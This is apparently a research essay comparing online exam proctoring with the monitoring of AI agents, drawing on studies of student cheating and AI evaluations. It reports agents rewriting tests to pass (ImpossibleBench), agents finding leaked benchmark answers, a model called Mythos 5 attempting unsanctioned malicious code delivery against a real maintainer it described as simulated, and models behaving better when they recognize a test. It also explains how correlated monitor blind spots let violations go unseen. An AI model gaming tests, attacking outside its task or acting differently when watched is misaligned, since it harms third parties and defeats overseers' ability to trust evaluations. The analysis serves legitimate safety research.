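Proctoring software often locks the browser as well as recording the student, so lower scores may come from blocking cheating rather than deterring it. *Cheating in online courses* (Dendir and Maxwell, 2020) provides better evidence about the camera's effect. It studied two online courses that introduced webcam recording for high-stakes exams without otherwise changing their structure. According to a passage quoted by ProctorU (2021), the courses had already used a special browser, a strict timer and randomized questions. Cheating still appeared to be common, often raising scores by about a letter grade. ProctorU had a commercial interest in publicizing this result, but it didn't fund the research, which used a different company's software.

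#### Anxiety

Testing the same students with and without a camera doesn't rule out anxiety as an explanation for lower scores, because the camera may make them more nervous. Balash and colleagues cite a study of students prone to test anxiety, in which exam stress was more closely linked to poor performance when the exam was proctored online. Wuthisatian (2020) found lower grades with online proctoring than with a proctor in the room. Both groups were supervised, so it is hard to blame the gap mainly on cheating. Wuthisatian attributes it to students' unfamiliarity with the online procedure.

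To separate the effects of anxiety from those of cheating, researchers need a comparison in which cheating would help little. Fask, Englander and Wang (2014) compared unproctored online students with students supervised in a room, on both a practice test and the real one. The online students did 14% worse on the practice test but 10% better on the real one. Few people would bother to cheat on a practice test, so the online setting probably lowered scores, and cheating on the real test probably more than made up the difference. Some of the online students may also have taken the practice test less seriously.

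*Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies, found that scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher without proctoring, or 2.4 points on an exam with a standard deviation of 12. The gap was smaller on tests whose answers are hard to find online. Anxiety about being watched should lower scores on those tests too, so the smaller gap suggests that cheating explains at least part of the difference. The original studies didn't report whether their tests measured the same ability with and without a proctor, which weakens the comparison.

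#### Less time

Proctored students may hurry to get away from the camera and make more mistakes, but working faster doesn't always lower scores. Balash and colleagues cite Hylton and colleagues (2016), who found no significant difference in scores even though unproctored students took longer. Speth and Burr (2025), in *Impact of proctored examinations on students' performance*, describe a 2023 study of an information technology course with the same pattern. The unproctored students may have spent the extra time looking up answers without much benefit, or they may have worked at a more comfortable pace.

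Proctoring probably deters some cheating, given the results of Karim's randomized experiment and the smaller gap on tests whose answers are hard to look up. But the studies vary a lot in quality. Fendler, Beard and Godbey object that most comparisons of unproctored and proctored exams have small samples or weak designs that researchers applied after the fact. Newer studies can have the same problem. *Exam Proctoring in Online Business Education* (Wuthisatian and Thanetsunthorn, 2025) found lower scores in a proctored section of an MBA course than in an unproctored one, but with only two sections, it is hard to know what else differed between them.

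### Comparing an agent's scores

Researchers can compare monitored and unmonitored behavior more cleanly in AI agents than in students, because the same agent can attempt a question twice without remembering the first attempt, and it can't drop out.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, did this with three agents that search the web. They suspected the agents were finding test answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts many AI datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the test with answers for about 3% of the questions. When the researchers blocked the website and asked those questions again, accuracy fell by about 15%.

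CAISI cites this result on a background page from its parent agency, NIST, but the page gives only a 15% decrease in performance, which sounds as if it applies to the whole test. A drop of 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions would lower the total score by only about half a percentage point, though that could still change the ranking of two closely matched models.

Asking the same questions twice matters because the questions with leaked answers might have been easier or harder than the rest. On GPQA, another set of difficult questions, the agents did no better on the leaked questions than on the others. But when Han and colleagues blocked the website and repeated the leaked questions, the comparison showed that the leak had helped one of the agents. The 2018 exam study improved on the 2017 one in a similar way, by using a more closely matched comparison.

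The result is an estimate of how much the agents gained from leaked answers. It could be too low, because the agents may have found the same answers on other websites, or too high, because the block may also have removed legitimate information.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on medical and scientific questions. In one older medical test, an agent could find nearly a quarter of the answers online. Their estimate is less secure because they mostly compared different questions and assumed that these were about equally difficult.

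Neither study tests deterrence, because a blocked website prevents cheating whether or not the agent knows that anyone is watching. To test deterrence, researchers have to vary what they tell the agent about monitoring.

### What rules and warnings do to an agent

An agent has no degree to lose, and it isn't clear that it fears punishment in anything like the way a student does. A warning that it is being watched might still clarify what the user wants, or remind the agent of situations in which training rewarded good behavior. If the agent has a hidden goal, the warning might instead lead it to wait until nobody is watching. During the monitored session, such an agent would behave the same as one that had understood the rule.

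In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested rules without any threat of monitoring. They gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. In every prompt, they told the agent not to change the tests. In the strictest prompt, they also told it to stop and explain any contradiction, and not to write code just to get past a faulty test.

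| Tasks | Model | Cheating with a looser prompt | Cheating with the strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short programming problems** | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| **Short programming problems** | o3 | more than 85% | 33% |
| **Faults in real software projects** | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| **Faults in real software projects** | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

The same kind of prompt that almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems made little difference on real projects. Perhaps the contradiction was harder to notice in a large project, or the rule had less influence during a longer session. A company should therefore test a rule on the kind of work its agents do.

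Giving the agent a legitimate way to stop helped more. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help, cheating on the real projects fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Letting agents submit several attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. An agent that keeps failing may turn to cheating if it has no acceptable way to give up.

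These models are more than a year old, but the strict prompt tested by Kouremetis and colleagues and the reviewer notice in *Truthgate* also reduced newer models' cheating without eliminating it. It is hard to know how much of the reduction was due to deterrence, because the strict prompt combined a threat with a list of rules, and a notice about a reviewer may also remind an agent that cheating is unacceptable.

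A company could separate these effects by randomly giving agents one of four prompts: a rule, a notice that someone will review the log, both, or neither. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 20% to 10%, it would need about 200 runs with each prompt. Those runs should cover many tasks, because a notice might reduce cheating on some tasks but not others.

### Telling an agent that its target is real

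Reminding students of the people harmed by cheating might make them cheat less. AISI's investigation of its July 2026 incident suggests that this kind of reminder can fail with an AI agent. In that incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a security test, and described the project's maintainer as part of a simulation.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the session from just before the attack, this time in an actual simulation. In long sessions, an agent relies on a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

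The model could draw the right conclusion when asked. After about four additions, it said more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. So a company can't assume an agent will behave well just because it gives good answers to questions about right and wrong.

An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, or 12%, with an interval of about 3% to 31%. The summary is an unusual place for a rule, and the same ban might have worked better in the user's original instructions. But even 3% would be far too high for an action that could do serious harm, so the company would still need to block the action.

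### When an agent recognizes a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 simulated security tasks to see how often they would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0% of runs.

This looks like a large improvement, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the task was testing their behavior. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

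Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at a rate *m* when it doesn't recognize one. Testers will then see misbehavior in (1 − *r*)*m* of their runs. If *r* is 95% and *m* is 20%, they will see misbehavior in only 1% of runs. In real work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, the rate could be close to 20%.

Testers could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but there may be too few of them. If only 5 of 100 runs qualify and the model behaves well in all 5, the true rate of misbehavior in such runs could still be as high as 52%. The model may also have suspected a test without writing it down.

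Recognizing a simulation can also make an agent behave worse, because it may think attacking an imaginary target is harmless. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were outside the task either way, but the model might have behaved differently if it had thought the target was real.

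Telling Claude Fable 5.2 in one sentence that it was taking a test greatly reduced its cheating in the small experiment mentioned earlier. But telling agents this in real use could encourage them to treat real people as simulated, as Mythos 5 did. A truthful notice that someone may review the log avoids that risk. Companies also can't rely on training a model to avoid a monitor's flags, because that can teach it to hide misconduct rather than stop it.

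### How copies of one model differ from a class

Catching one student cheating doesn't tell a university much about the rest of the class, but copies of one AI model are far more alike. If one copy breaks a rule, others will probably do the same in some similar sessions, though not in all of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs (21%, with an interval of about 10% to 36%).

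Catching one copy of an AI agent cheating is therefore a good reason to search the records of other copies, while a university that catches one student has much less reason to search every other student's exam. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's search for break-ins began with about 141,000 transcripts from security tests and later expanded to many from training and other tests.

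Deterrence by example doesn't easily carry over to AI agents. Students who hear that a classmate failed for cheating may decide not to risk it. An agent in another session normally doesn't know that the company caught a copy of it, so the company has to change the model, its instructions or what it can access. But such a change can reach every copy at once.

The disadvantage of similar copies of an AI agent is that a monitor may miss the same thing every time. Suppose it catches half of all violations. If each violation has an independent 50% chance of detection, the monitor has only a 0.1% chance of missing all of ten violations. But if it always catches half of the *kinds* of violation and never catches the rest, and every copy commits the same kind, the chance of missing all ten is 50%. Students in a class usually cheat in more varied ways, so a proctor has a better chance of noticing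 at least one case.

For the same reason, running one test on 1,000 copies of a model is more like giving one student the same exam 1,000 times than testing 1,000 students. It gives a precise rate for that test but doesn't show what the model would do in a different situation.

The problem can be worse if the monitor is also a copy of the agent's model, because it may accept the same bad justification that misled the agent. A model from another company may have different weaknesses, but the two will still share some. In AISI's replays of the July incident, six of the seven models tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently continued the attack even though, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people.
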